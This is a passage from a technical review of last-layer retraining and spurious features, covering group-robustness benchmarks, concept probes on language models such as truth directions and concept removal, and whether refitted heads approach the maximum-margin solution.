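In the second row, the new head has to multiply the feature by about three to recover part of the core signal, which also magnifies the noise from the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues proved related bounds for linear networks with one hidden layer and several features. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting the head approaches at most 1 + σ²_core/σ²_spu times the lowest possible error. If the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the same ratio. The theory assumes that the encoder has far fewer features than the input has coordinates, so it can't keep all the information in the input.

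To test this on images, they flipped some Waterbirds labels while keeping the background's agreement with the label at 95%. The data used to refit the head also contained flipped labels, but the test labels were correct. Flipped labels make the usual four groups meaningless, so they defined two groups by background alone. These percentages are therefore higher than four-group figures would be.

| Flipped labels, % | Head on fine-tuned encoder | Head on pretrained encoder |
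|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| 6 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 93.1 |

Fine-tuning improved the features when the labels were clean but harmed them once about 6% of the labels were flipped, slightly more than the share of images whose background disagrees with the label (5%). Ye and colleagues compressed the pretrained encoder's features to their main directions of variance. Label noise did not affect this encoder because it was not trained on the noisy labels. On CelebA, fine-tuning still helped when 10% of the labels were flipped, but its advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

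Their remedy keeps both kinds of features. It freezes a compressed copy of the pretrained features, a quarter of the total in their main experiments, and trains a second copy of the network with ERM to supply the rest. With 10% flipped labels on Waterbirds, a new head on the combined features reached 92.4%. With clean labels it reached 94.5%, half a point below ordinary fine-tuning.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

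In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but no malignant case does. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

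| Group | ERM, % | New head, % |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. By the usual definition, it rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

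Le and colleagues also looked at individual features. Some responded only to the patch, some only to the lesion, and some to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch. The new head gave zero weight to many of the patch-only features but kept some that switched. A linear head cannot undo this switch within a feature, although other features may still encode the lesion. The evidence is a few activation maps, which highlight the image regions a feature responds to, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may be inaccurate.

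In the new head, 96% of the weights were zero, which was taken as a sign that it had identified irrelevant features. But the balanced set used to train it had only 240 images. An L1 penalty generally leaves no more non-zero weights than there are examples, so at least 88% of the 2,048 weights would have been zero whatever the features represented.

The group accuracies also cast doubt on how much the patches matter here. The ERM network did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch, as expected if the cause were the shortage of malignant images (1,914 against 14,445 benign ones). After refitting, accuracy was above 95% on both patched groups and much lower on the unpatched ones. The new head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new spurious feature created by how the data were built.

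### Heads on earlier layers

Uselis and Oh found an advantage for earlier layers on Coloured MNIST and MultiCelebA, but it did not hold generally. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 head scored 94.0% in its worst group with the second-to-last hidden layer and 93.9% with the last hidden layer. For vision transformers, earlier layers gained at most 1.3 points.

Earlier layers helped more when shifted examples were scarce. With at most 3% of them available for fitting the head, the best earlier layer led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA were largest when Uselis and Oh fitted the heads only on the original biased training set, without balancing it.

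| Benchmark | Last hidden layer, worst group, % | Best earlier layer, worst group, % |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The method still needs some group-labeled data from the shifted distribution, because the layer is chosen by its accuracy on that data. Even so, the CelebA result shows that the same biased examples can produce a much better head if the features come from an earlier layer.

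To explain the difference, they measured how far a group's test examples lie from its training examples. For each layer, they divided the average squared distance between training and test features by the average squared distance among the training features, and took the absolute difference between this ratio and 1. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the minority groups scored highest at the last hidden layer and much lower at earlier layers. This matches the shift Kirichenko and colleagues saw when they refitted heads on images the encoder had trained on, and suggests that memorisation is strongest near the output.

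Using every layer does not always improve worst-group accuracy. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted a head on the features of every layer of a ResNet-50, with a penalty that discards whole features. They then kept the highest-scoring features and refitted a head on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On the skin-image dataset HAM10000, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, which is within the variation between runs.

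Most of the selected features came from the deeper layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from the early layers. They attributed this to strong spurious features in those layers. Earlier layers can supply spurious features as well as core ones, and which ones a head uses still depends on the data it is fitted on.

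## 2022–2026: Concept probes on language models

Researchers also fit linear heads, called concept probes, to find out what a language model represents. They run the model on labelled sentences, record its activations (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) and train a probe on them to predict whether a concept such as truth or positive sentiment is present. If the probe is accurate, they may conclude that the model represents the concept and that the probe's weight vector is the direction that encodes it. If the probe relies on a spurious feature, it misclassifies texts in which that feature no longer correlates with the concept, and the researchers mistake a mixture of features for the concept.

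High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising which words have which label, so researchers also fit probes to random labels for each word and compare the two accuracies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that activations have so many dimensions that probes easily pick up spurious correlations, and recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses.

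### When the concept is fully encoded

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, asked whether a probe would ignore other features if the concept were as easy to read as possible. In their example, a network predicts a person's profession and the probe looks for gender. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a maximum-margin probe on frozen features and assumes that

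- the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates,
- the concept features alone separate the concept labels,
- the decision boundary passes through the origin,
- some direction in the main-task features gives the right concept label for every margin point, meaning the training points nearest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin probe always puts some weight on the main-task features.

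The proof rotates the concept-only probe w slightly towards that direction, represented by a unit vector e. The new probe, αw + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)·e with α just below 1, has the same length as w. At α = 0.99, each margin point loses 0.01 of its score of 1 but gains 0.14‖w‖ times its value along e, and the gain exceeds the loss once α is close enough to 1. All other points start with scores above 1, so a small enough rotation keeps them above 1. The rotated probe therefore has a larger margin than the concept-only one.

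The two points from the geometric skew example, (0.25, 1) and (1, −1), show the effect. The concept-only probe is (4, 0), with scores of 1 and 4. Rotating it to α = 0.9 gives (3.6, 1.74), with scores of 2.64 and 1.86. The smaller score rises from 1 to 1.86 while the norm stays at 4.

The lemma needs fewer assumptions than the 2021 theorem on geometric skew. The spurious features can take any values and can depend on the core features within a class, and the norm need not grow with the training set. But the lemma shows only that the spurious weight is not zero, whereas the earlier theorem bounds its size.

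Kumar and colleagues also proved that the fourth condition is necessary when the concept has a single coordinate, which agrees with the zero spurious weight in the four-point data set. With more concept coordinates, the probe can use other features even if the condition fails. For example, suppose two points, after multiplication by their labels, are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −0.5), where the third coordinate belongs to the main task. No weight on that coordinate alone gives both points the right sign, yet the maximum-margin probe is about (0.78, 1.11, 0.22), so it still uses that coordinate.

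In high dimensions, the fourth condition is easy to meet even without any correlation between the concept and the main-task features. A concept-only probe typically has at most as many margin points as there are concept features. If the main-task features of these points are linearly independent, then whatever labels the points have, some direction in those features fits them. So when a concept takes up few of a model's dimensions, almost any maximum-margin probe for it will put some weight on other dimensions. That weight could be too small to matter, and the lemma doesn't establish when it is.

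### Detecting and removing concepts

Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on MultiNLI, two sets of tweets and a synthetic text task. On the real data they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. Each task paired a main label with a concept: contradiction with negation words, mentioning another user with the author's gender, sentiment with the author's race, and, in the synthetic task, number words with sentence length. They varied κ, the share of examples in which label and concept agreed, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards.

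They first trained main-task classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so that the concept could not help, and then probed the resulting features for the concept. On MultiNLI and the synthetic text, the probe was about 50% accurate at κ = 0.5, as it should be if the features lack the concept, but its accuracy rose with κ because it could use the main-task feature. A probe that uses only the main label predicts the concept correctly in a fraction κ of the examples, so at κ = 0.8 it could reach 80% accuracy on a concept that the features do not contain. When the synthetic features did contain sentence length, accuracy was about 94.5% with no correlation between the concept and the main label, and it rose further with correlation.

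Errors in a probe's direction also affect methods that use probes to delete a concept. Null-space projection fits a probe, removes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and repeats. Suppose the first coordinate encodes profession and the second gender, and the gender probe has direction (0.6, 0.8). Projection moves (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the first coordinate ignored gender before the projection, but it can now put these two people, who have the same profession, in different classes because of their gender.

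Kumar and colleagues applied the method to main-task classifiers that did not use the concept, so correctly removing the concept should have changed nothing. On the synthetic text, main-task accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ. With correlated data, accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on both sets of tweets. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. When accuracy began to drop on the synthetic text at κ = 0.8, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal.

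These failures can also mislead researchers about the model. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers project out a concept and infer that the model uses it if main-task accuracy drops. They would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

Adversarial removal, which trains the encoder to make a concept probe fail, did little better. On MultiNLI it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and on the other three data sets it produced no significant reduction. The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off above 50%, at a value proportional to κ. A probe using only the main-task features would reach the same accuracy, so that accuracy can't be used to tell whether the concept is gone.

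It is less clear that the maximum margin caused these results. In the removal experiments on real text, each probe trained for one pass over 8,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 250 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The probes were therefore probably far from the maximum margin. The statistical skew, which acts early in training, would lead to the same reliance on correlated features. The short training also makes the 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5 weaker evidence that the concept was absent.

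### The direction of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that encodes whether a statement is true. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give some reason to expect such a direction. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones. The model learned to separate true from false linearly because this helped it predict the text that followed.

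The obvious spurious feature is the probability of the text. For statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text, and for Spanish–English translations the correlation is 0.95. For negated statements, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the unnegated statements could therefore score well by detecting probability rather than truth.

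Marks and Tegmark also pointed out a problem that arises even when the other feature is uncorrelated with truth. Suppose each activation is y·t + f·u, where t is the truth direction, u is the direction of another feature, y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is 3 or −3 regardless of whether the statement is true. Let t and u have length 1 and lie 60° apart. Logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin probe, which here is perpendicular to u, because any response to u would bring some examples closer to the boundary. The probe therefore points 30° away from t, and it would tilt further if the angle between t and u were smaller.

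Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. In the example, f averages to zero in both classes, so the difference is exactly 2t.

The mean-difference direction classifies the example badly, however. Its scores, signed so that positive means correct, are proportional to 1 + 1.5 and 1 − 1.5, so it is wrong half the time, whereas the maximum-margin probe makes no errors. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the mean difference to represent the concept, but to classify test data from the training distribution they multiply it by the inverse of the within-class covariance. They prove that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the resulting direction is the one logistic regression finds with unlimited data.

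### Transfer and interventions

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. With the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified over 95% of the Spanish–English translations correctly with every training method. Mean-difference probes transferred about as well as logistic regression probes on these models and worse on the smallest one. Adding negated or opposite statements to the training data improved transfer.

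They also trained probes on 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the translations, where true statements tend to be more probable than false ones, but worse than chance on some data sets where true statements tend to be less probable. The models must therefore encode something about truth besides probability.

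A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the probe's direction, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the models. They gave the models translation statements, asked whether each was TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements. An effect of 0 means that the answers did not change, and 1 means that the model labeled the false statements TRUE as confidently as the true ones.

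| Probe trained on | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

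Subtracting the direction from true statements gave similar results for the 13-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, both methods had effects near 1 with every truth data set.

The mean difference had the larger effect in every row, but part of that advantage may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. For the mean-difference probe, the shift is the whole difference between the two averages. For any other probe, it is only the part of that difference along the probe's direction, which is always shorter, and half as long when the probe is 60° from the mean difference.

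In the last row, a direction fitted to text probability changed the smaller model's verdicts almost as much as one fitted to true and false statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations. If so, a large effect on these statements does not show that a direction encodes truth rather than a spurious feature correlated with it.

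### Mean differences on correlated data

The argument for the mean difference assumes that the other feature varies independently of the concept. That assumption does not hold for the four points (±1, ±B) with a majority share of 90%. The spurious coordinate averages 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B among positive examples and −0.8B among negative ones, so half the difference of the means is (1, 0.8B).

The mean-difference direction gives majority examples a score of 1 + 0.8B² and minority examples 1 − 0.8B², so it misclassifies every minority example once B exceeds about 1.12. The maximum-margin head puts no weight on the spurious coordinate on the same data. The mean difference corrects the tilt caused by directions that are not perpendicular, but it also puts weight on any spurious feature that correlates with the label in the training set, in proportion to that feature's size.

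Correcting for the covariance helps only partly. If the core coordinate has noise variance s², the corrected weights are 1/s² on the core coordinate and 2.22/B on the spurious one. The size B cancels out of the scores, but the average minority score is still negative when s² exceeds 0.45. Marks and Tegmark used the uncorrected version whenever they tested a probe on a different kind of statement.

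Balancing the groups removes the spurious weight because the spurious coordinate then averages to zero in both classes. Training on statements together with their negations works in a similar way. The strength of the association between a city and a country correlates positively with truth in one half of the data and negatively in the other, so its contributions tend to cancel. This probably explains part of the gain in the table from adding negations. It does not explain why adding "smaller than" statements reduced the effect of interventions on the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probe more accurate on the translations.

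### A probe that reads punctuation

Correlations of this kind also occur in ordinary probing data sets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) fitted probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, mainly to test whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a very large set. Ideally, each latent stands for a recognisable concept. Probes on latents did not consistently beat ordinary ones, but the latents made some spurious features easy to see.

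One task was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary logistic regression probe had learned the same cue. When they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy could have concluded that Gemma represents whether a machine wrote a text.

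Reading activations at the last token probably makes probes more likely to rely on spurious directions. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions of largest variance at a statement's last word sometimes reflected the word itself, grouping statements that ended in "China" whether or not they were true. They avoided this by taking activations at the full stop after each statement.

For another task, picking out headlines from the Obama years, the best single latent had an AUC of 0.78 and responded to strings of numbers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) directly tested whether concept probes rely on spurious features, by comparing each one with a second probe deliberately trained on features that correlate with the concept but are not necessary for it. Ordinary probes often classified accurately while relying heavily on spurious features. Their training sets had equal numbers of positive and negative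 examples, but this does not ensure that spurious features are equally common in both classes.

Probes also fail on new data for reasons other than spurious features. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which their latent-based probes did badly after a shift in the inputs, and asked another language model to rank each probe's eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. On the third task, the paper reports a change of 0.077 but contradicts itself about whether pruning helped.

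One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The most relevant latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The latent encoded the English wording of the concept rather than a spurious feature.

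## 2025: Do retrained heads reach the maximum margin?

Most of the theorems so far describe the maximum-margin head, which gradient descent approaches only at a logarithmic rate. How far they apply to heads in use depends on how close those heads come to the maximum margin. The most direct measurements of this come from a study of why refitting a head seemed to help even on data as unbalanced as the training set.

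### A gain without better data

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compared two ways to use a fixed training set. One trained a whole network on all the data, and the other trained it on 95% and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%. Every stage sampled the classes equally often, and no step used group labels, even to choose settings. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments but lowered it on MultiNLI, perhaps because the network was trained on 5% less data.

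They called the gain a "free lunch" and did not settle its cause. The 5% had the same group imbalance as the rest of the data, so better balance did not seem to explain the gain.

### The collapse hypothesis

Hill and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, first tried to explain the gain through neural collapse, a tendency late in training for the features of each class's training examples to converge towards their mean. Earlier work had found this collapse on training examples but not on new ones.

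The majority dominates the class means, which lie at ±(1, 0.9B) for the four points (±1, ±B) with a majority share of 95%. If every training example sat at its class mean, the maximum-margin head would point along (1, 0.9B) and misclassify minority examples once B exceeded about 1.05. Refitting the head on held-out features would use the minority points' actual positions. Gradient descent would then lead it towards a maximum-margin head that puts no weight on the background, as on the original four points. Chaudhuri and colleagues had shown that the maximum-margin head can be the most robust one under some conditions on the tails of the data.

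This explanation needs the training features to collapse and the refitted head to come close to the maximum margin. Hill and colleagues tested both.

### No sign of collapse

They measured collapse by

NC₁ = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With two classes this reduces to v/(2m²), where m is half the distance between the class means and v is the variance within classes along the line that joins them. Full collapse gives zero.

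They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the image benchmarks and BERT on the text benchmarks for more than three times the usual number of steps. NC₁ fell in the first few passes through the data, then stayed roughly level, ending within a factor of ten of its value on held-out examples. Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer about the size of a ResNet-50, behaved the same way on Waterbirds and CelebA.

A matrix with 100,352 rows takes too much memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace from K random vectors. With two classes, Σ_B has only one non-zero direction however many features there are, so the standard error is at least √(2/K) of the true value. That is at least 45% with the ten vectors they used for images and 82% with the three they used for CivilComments. This contradicts their argument that the relative error shrinks as the number of features grows. Even so, errors of this size are very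 unlikely to hide a fall towards zero.

The number 100,352 corresponds to 2,048 features at each of 49 image positions, but the head receives only the 2,048 averages over positions. The study therefore seems to have measured collapse before this averaging, and the averaged features could behave differently.

### Ten times the usual steps

Hill and colleagues next refitted the last layer on held-out features with the unpenalised logistic loss, and fitted a support vector machine to the same features. They scaled both weight vectors to length 1 and measured the length of their difference, which is 0 for identical directions and √2 for perpendicular ones. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the refitted layer's direction had not converged to the support vector machine's after ten times the usual number of steps.

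This experiment used a step size of 0.001, a tenth of that in the paper's other refitting experiments. Small gradient steps produce about the same head whenever the step size times the number of steps is the same, so this head had trained for about as long as the ordinary refitted heads, despite taking more steps. The result shows that ordinary heads stop well short of the maximum margin, but the experiment didn't test ten times as much training. In theory, that would make little difference. On the four points with a 90% majority, going from t = 1,000 to t = 10,000 lowers the same distance only from 0.17 to 0.13.

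The comparison also requires separable data. The Waterbirds held-out set has about 960 images for 2,048 features, so a linear head can very probably separate them. CelebA has about 9,900 held-out images for the same number of features, and CivilComments has about 22,600 comments for BERT's 768. If no head separates these sets, the hard-margin problem has no solution, and gradient descent approaches the finite minimum of the loss that Ji and Telgarsky described. Hill and colleagues do not report whether the sets were separable, and Stromberg and colleagues consider inseparable retraining sets common. On CelebA and CivilComments, the remaining distance may therefore mean that training was approaching the loss minimum instead of the maximum margin.

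Whole networks do move somewhat towards larger margins. *Position* (2026) cites work by Lyu and Li in which the margins of small networks, corrected for the size of the weights, kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the training error reached zero. This growth does not show how far the networks still were from the maximum margin.

### Smallest margins and accuracy

If large margins made refitted heads robust, a group's test accuracy should rise with its smallest margin on the held-out set. Hill and colleagues computed the correlation between the two for each group over three training runs. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the groups of each benchmark.

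| Benchmark | ResNet-50 or BERT | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | not tested |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | not tested |

They concluded that the smallest margin does not predict group accuracy, but the correlations are weak evidence either way. If each coefficient was computed from three pairs of values, one per run, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value about two-thirds of the time.

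Their definition of the margin is also a problem because it uses the smallest score among only the correctly classified points and does not divide by the length of the weight vector. Suppose one group has signed scores of −2, −1, 0.5 and 3, and another has 0.4, 2, 3 and 4. The first group gets the larger margin, 0.5 against 0.4, even though the head misclassifies half of it. The margin also grows whenever the weights are scaled up, even if the boundary stays in place.

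The skew theories don't predict this correlation either. In the geometric skew example, the maximum-margin head gives the nearest majority and minority points alike a score of 1, but still misclassifies new minority examples with small core values.

### Group balance as the explanation

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group within a class. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the ERM training data and the held-out data used for refitting. They kept the classes equal in size and used the same total number of examples in each stage at every ratio. As a baseline, they trained networks by ERM on both parts of the data together.

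Refitting clearly beat the baseline only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the ERM training set, and it hurt performance when the held-out ratio was lower. A head refitted at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained by ERM at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The pattern was the same for Swin-Tiny on the image benchmarks.

They also report the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and of refitted heads, averaged over the five held-out ratios. It was 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.74 on CelebA, above 0.99 on CivilComments and 0.80 on MultiNLI. Each coefficient appears to be computed with the held-out ratio fixed and the ERM ratio varying. If so, a high value would show that an encoder trained on better-balanced groups gives a better refitted head. The comparison with the baseline is better evidence that the balance of the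 refitting data matters.

On the benchmarks with their original proportions, refitting the head on new examples without any balancing lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM.

### How class balancing balances groups

Balancing classes also changes the group proportions, by an amount that depends on the data set. LaBonte and colleagues refitted heads on half of each validation set, either left as it was, balanced by class, or balanced by group. The table shows their worst-group accuracies and the share of the smallest group, calculated from the validation group sizes. CivilComments has four groups here.

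| Benchmark | Smallest group as it was, % | With equal classes, % | Accuracy, unbalanced | Accuracy, equal classes | Accuracy, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 4.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

The Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds within each class, so balancing the classes gives each of the four groups a 25% share, and the two heads perform alike. On CivilComments, balancing the classes comes close to balancing the groups. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing. Hill and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern.

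CelebA fits less well. Balancing the classes still leaves 16 blond women for every blond man, yet accuracy rises by more than 30 points. Much of this gain probably comes from the boundary shifting towards non-blond faces, which helps every blond person, rather than from less reliance on gender.

The original "free lunch" still needs an explanation, because both its network and its refitted head were trained with equal classes. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. On these data sets, drawing the rare class more often destabilises training of a whole network and can sharply lower worst-group accuracy, but refitting a linear layer avoids this. A class-balanced head recovered the accuracy of the best class-balanced network even when the encoder came from a bad one. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to the balanced validation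 images. However, LaBonte and colleagues also split the training set alone, and validation images cannot explain any gain there.

The balancing method also matters. In group-balanced refitting on CelebA, discarding examples from the larger groups consistently beat sampling minority examples more often or giving them more weight. Memorisation may explain this. Half the validation set contains about 91 blond men, few enough that a head with 2,048 features can fit them using their individual noise. None of the three methods adds new blond men, but discarding examples from the other groups reduces the advantage of the spurious solution.

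### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, balance groups without group labels in the refitting data. They train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 20%, giving example i the weight

μᵢ = β_y exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_y exp(−γp̂ⱼ).

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, β_y is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of one with p̂ = 0.95 in the same class. Because the ERM network errs mostly on minority examples, they receive most of the extra weight. On Waterbirds, each of the four groups received between 15% and 31% of the total weight at this value of γ,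 although the groups' shares of the images range from 1% to 73%. With γ = 0, the method is ordinary class balancing.

Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. On CelebA, no value of γ balanced the groups, because the ERM network also does badly on blond women, who far outnumber blond men and so receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the ERM predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Refitting on the same data with weights based on true group labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%.

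Qiu and colleagues' method works partly because its heads stay away from the maximum margin. Its refitting set on Waterbirds has about 960 images for 2,048 features. If a head separates these images, the theory of reweighting implies that the example weights have no effect in the limit of long training. The method avoids this limit by starting from the ERM head, optionally adding a penalty λ‖w − w_ERM‖² for moving away from it, and keeping the step with the best validation accuracy. In one test with γ = 4, no penalty and 100 gradient steps, worst-group accuracy was 84.4%, against 72.6% for ERM.

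### When equal groups are not the best

Weighting groups equally is convenient, but the head with the lowest worst-group error may need unequal weights because some groups are harder to classify than others. Suppose a head is only a threshold on a single score, which is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 in group A, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in group B. If the groups have equal weight and the head minimises total error, it misclassifies 11% of A and 35% of B. Giving B twice the weight makes both errors 25%.

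Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, found such weights by optimisation. They fitted a head to a held-out portion of the training set, about a tenth of it, with a weight on each example. They then adjusted the weights until the loss on a small group-labelled set was low for every group, using influence functions to estimate how a small change in one example's weight would change the fitted head. In the best heads, minority groups had gained weight, but the groups' total weights were unequal, and weights varied widely within each group.

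The method reached 78.5% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% for the group-balanced heads of Kirichenko and colleagues. The two were level on Waterbirds, and Kirichenko's heads were slightly better on CelebA. The MultiNLI gain may come from more data as well as the weights, because a tenth of the training set is about 20,600 sentence pairs and group-balanced subsampling keeps fewer than 4,000. But Hill and colleagues also saw MultiNLI accuracy drop as the held-out groups approached equal size, with the total held constant.

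Group balance also doesn't fully explain the results on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues refitted the head on the held-out examples that an early-stopped copy of the network got most wrong, and reached 73.3%, compared with 70.8% for their own group-balanced head. It therefore seems too strong to say, as Hill and colleagues do, that group-balanced refitting is probably the upper limit for methods without group labels.

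### Heads that stop early

Statistical skew describes a head whose training stops early better than the maximum-margin theorems do. That skew comes from unequal group sizes, which fits the finding that a refitted head's robustness depends largely on the balance of the refitting data. The finding does not isolate statistical skew, because equal groups also reduce geometric skew and make memorisation a less efficient solution. Copying minority examples instead of adding new ones would separate these effects, as it did in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments. In Hill and colleagues' tests on CelebA, copying did worse than discarding majority examples, so group counts were probably not the only factor there.

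The theorems of Sagawa, Nagarajan and Puli and their colleagues are about the maximum-margin head, and may not accurately describe a head that has trained for only 20 passes. Whether retrained heads get close to the maximum margin therefore needs separate evidence. Many people also fit heads with a penalty, and these converge to the minimum of a penalised loss instead of the maximum margin. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) includes probes fitted this way, with the penalty strength chosen on validation data and the solver run until the gradient was almost zero.

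Hill and colleagues did not measure how their heads' reliance on the spurious feature changed over time, and they did not report the worst-group accuracy of the support vector machines they fitted. That accuracy would show whether the heads' distance from the maximum margin helps or harms minority groups. Waterbirds is the natural dataset for measuring it, because its held-out images are few enough for a linear head to separate and a standard solver can find the exact maximum-margin head without gradient descent.

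## 2026: High-variance directions and whitening

Many heads are trained with early stopping or a penalty, so an explanation of their behaviour can't assume that they reach the maximum margin. Holstege and colleagues proposed an explanation based on variance. If a feature takes large values, a small weight on it can change the score a lot, and both the maximum margin and an L2 penalty (proportional to the squared norm of the weights) favour small weights. A head therefore tends to rely on the spurious feature when that feature varies more than the core feature. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance.

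### Variance along each direction

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For n training examples with mean zero, it is

Σ̂ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the data's covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along uₖ.

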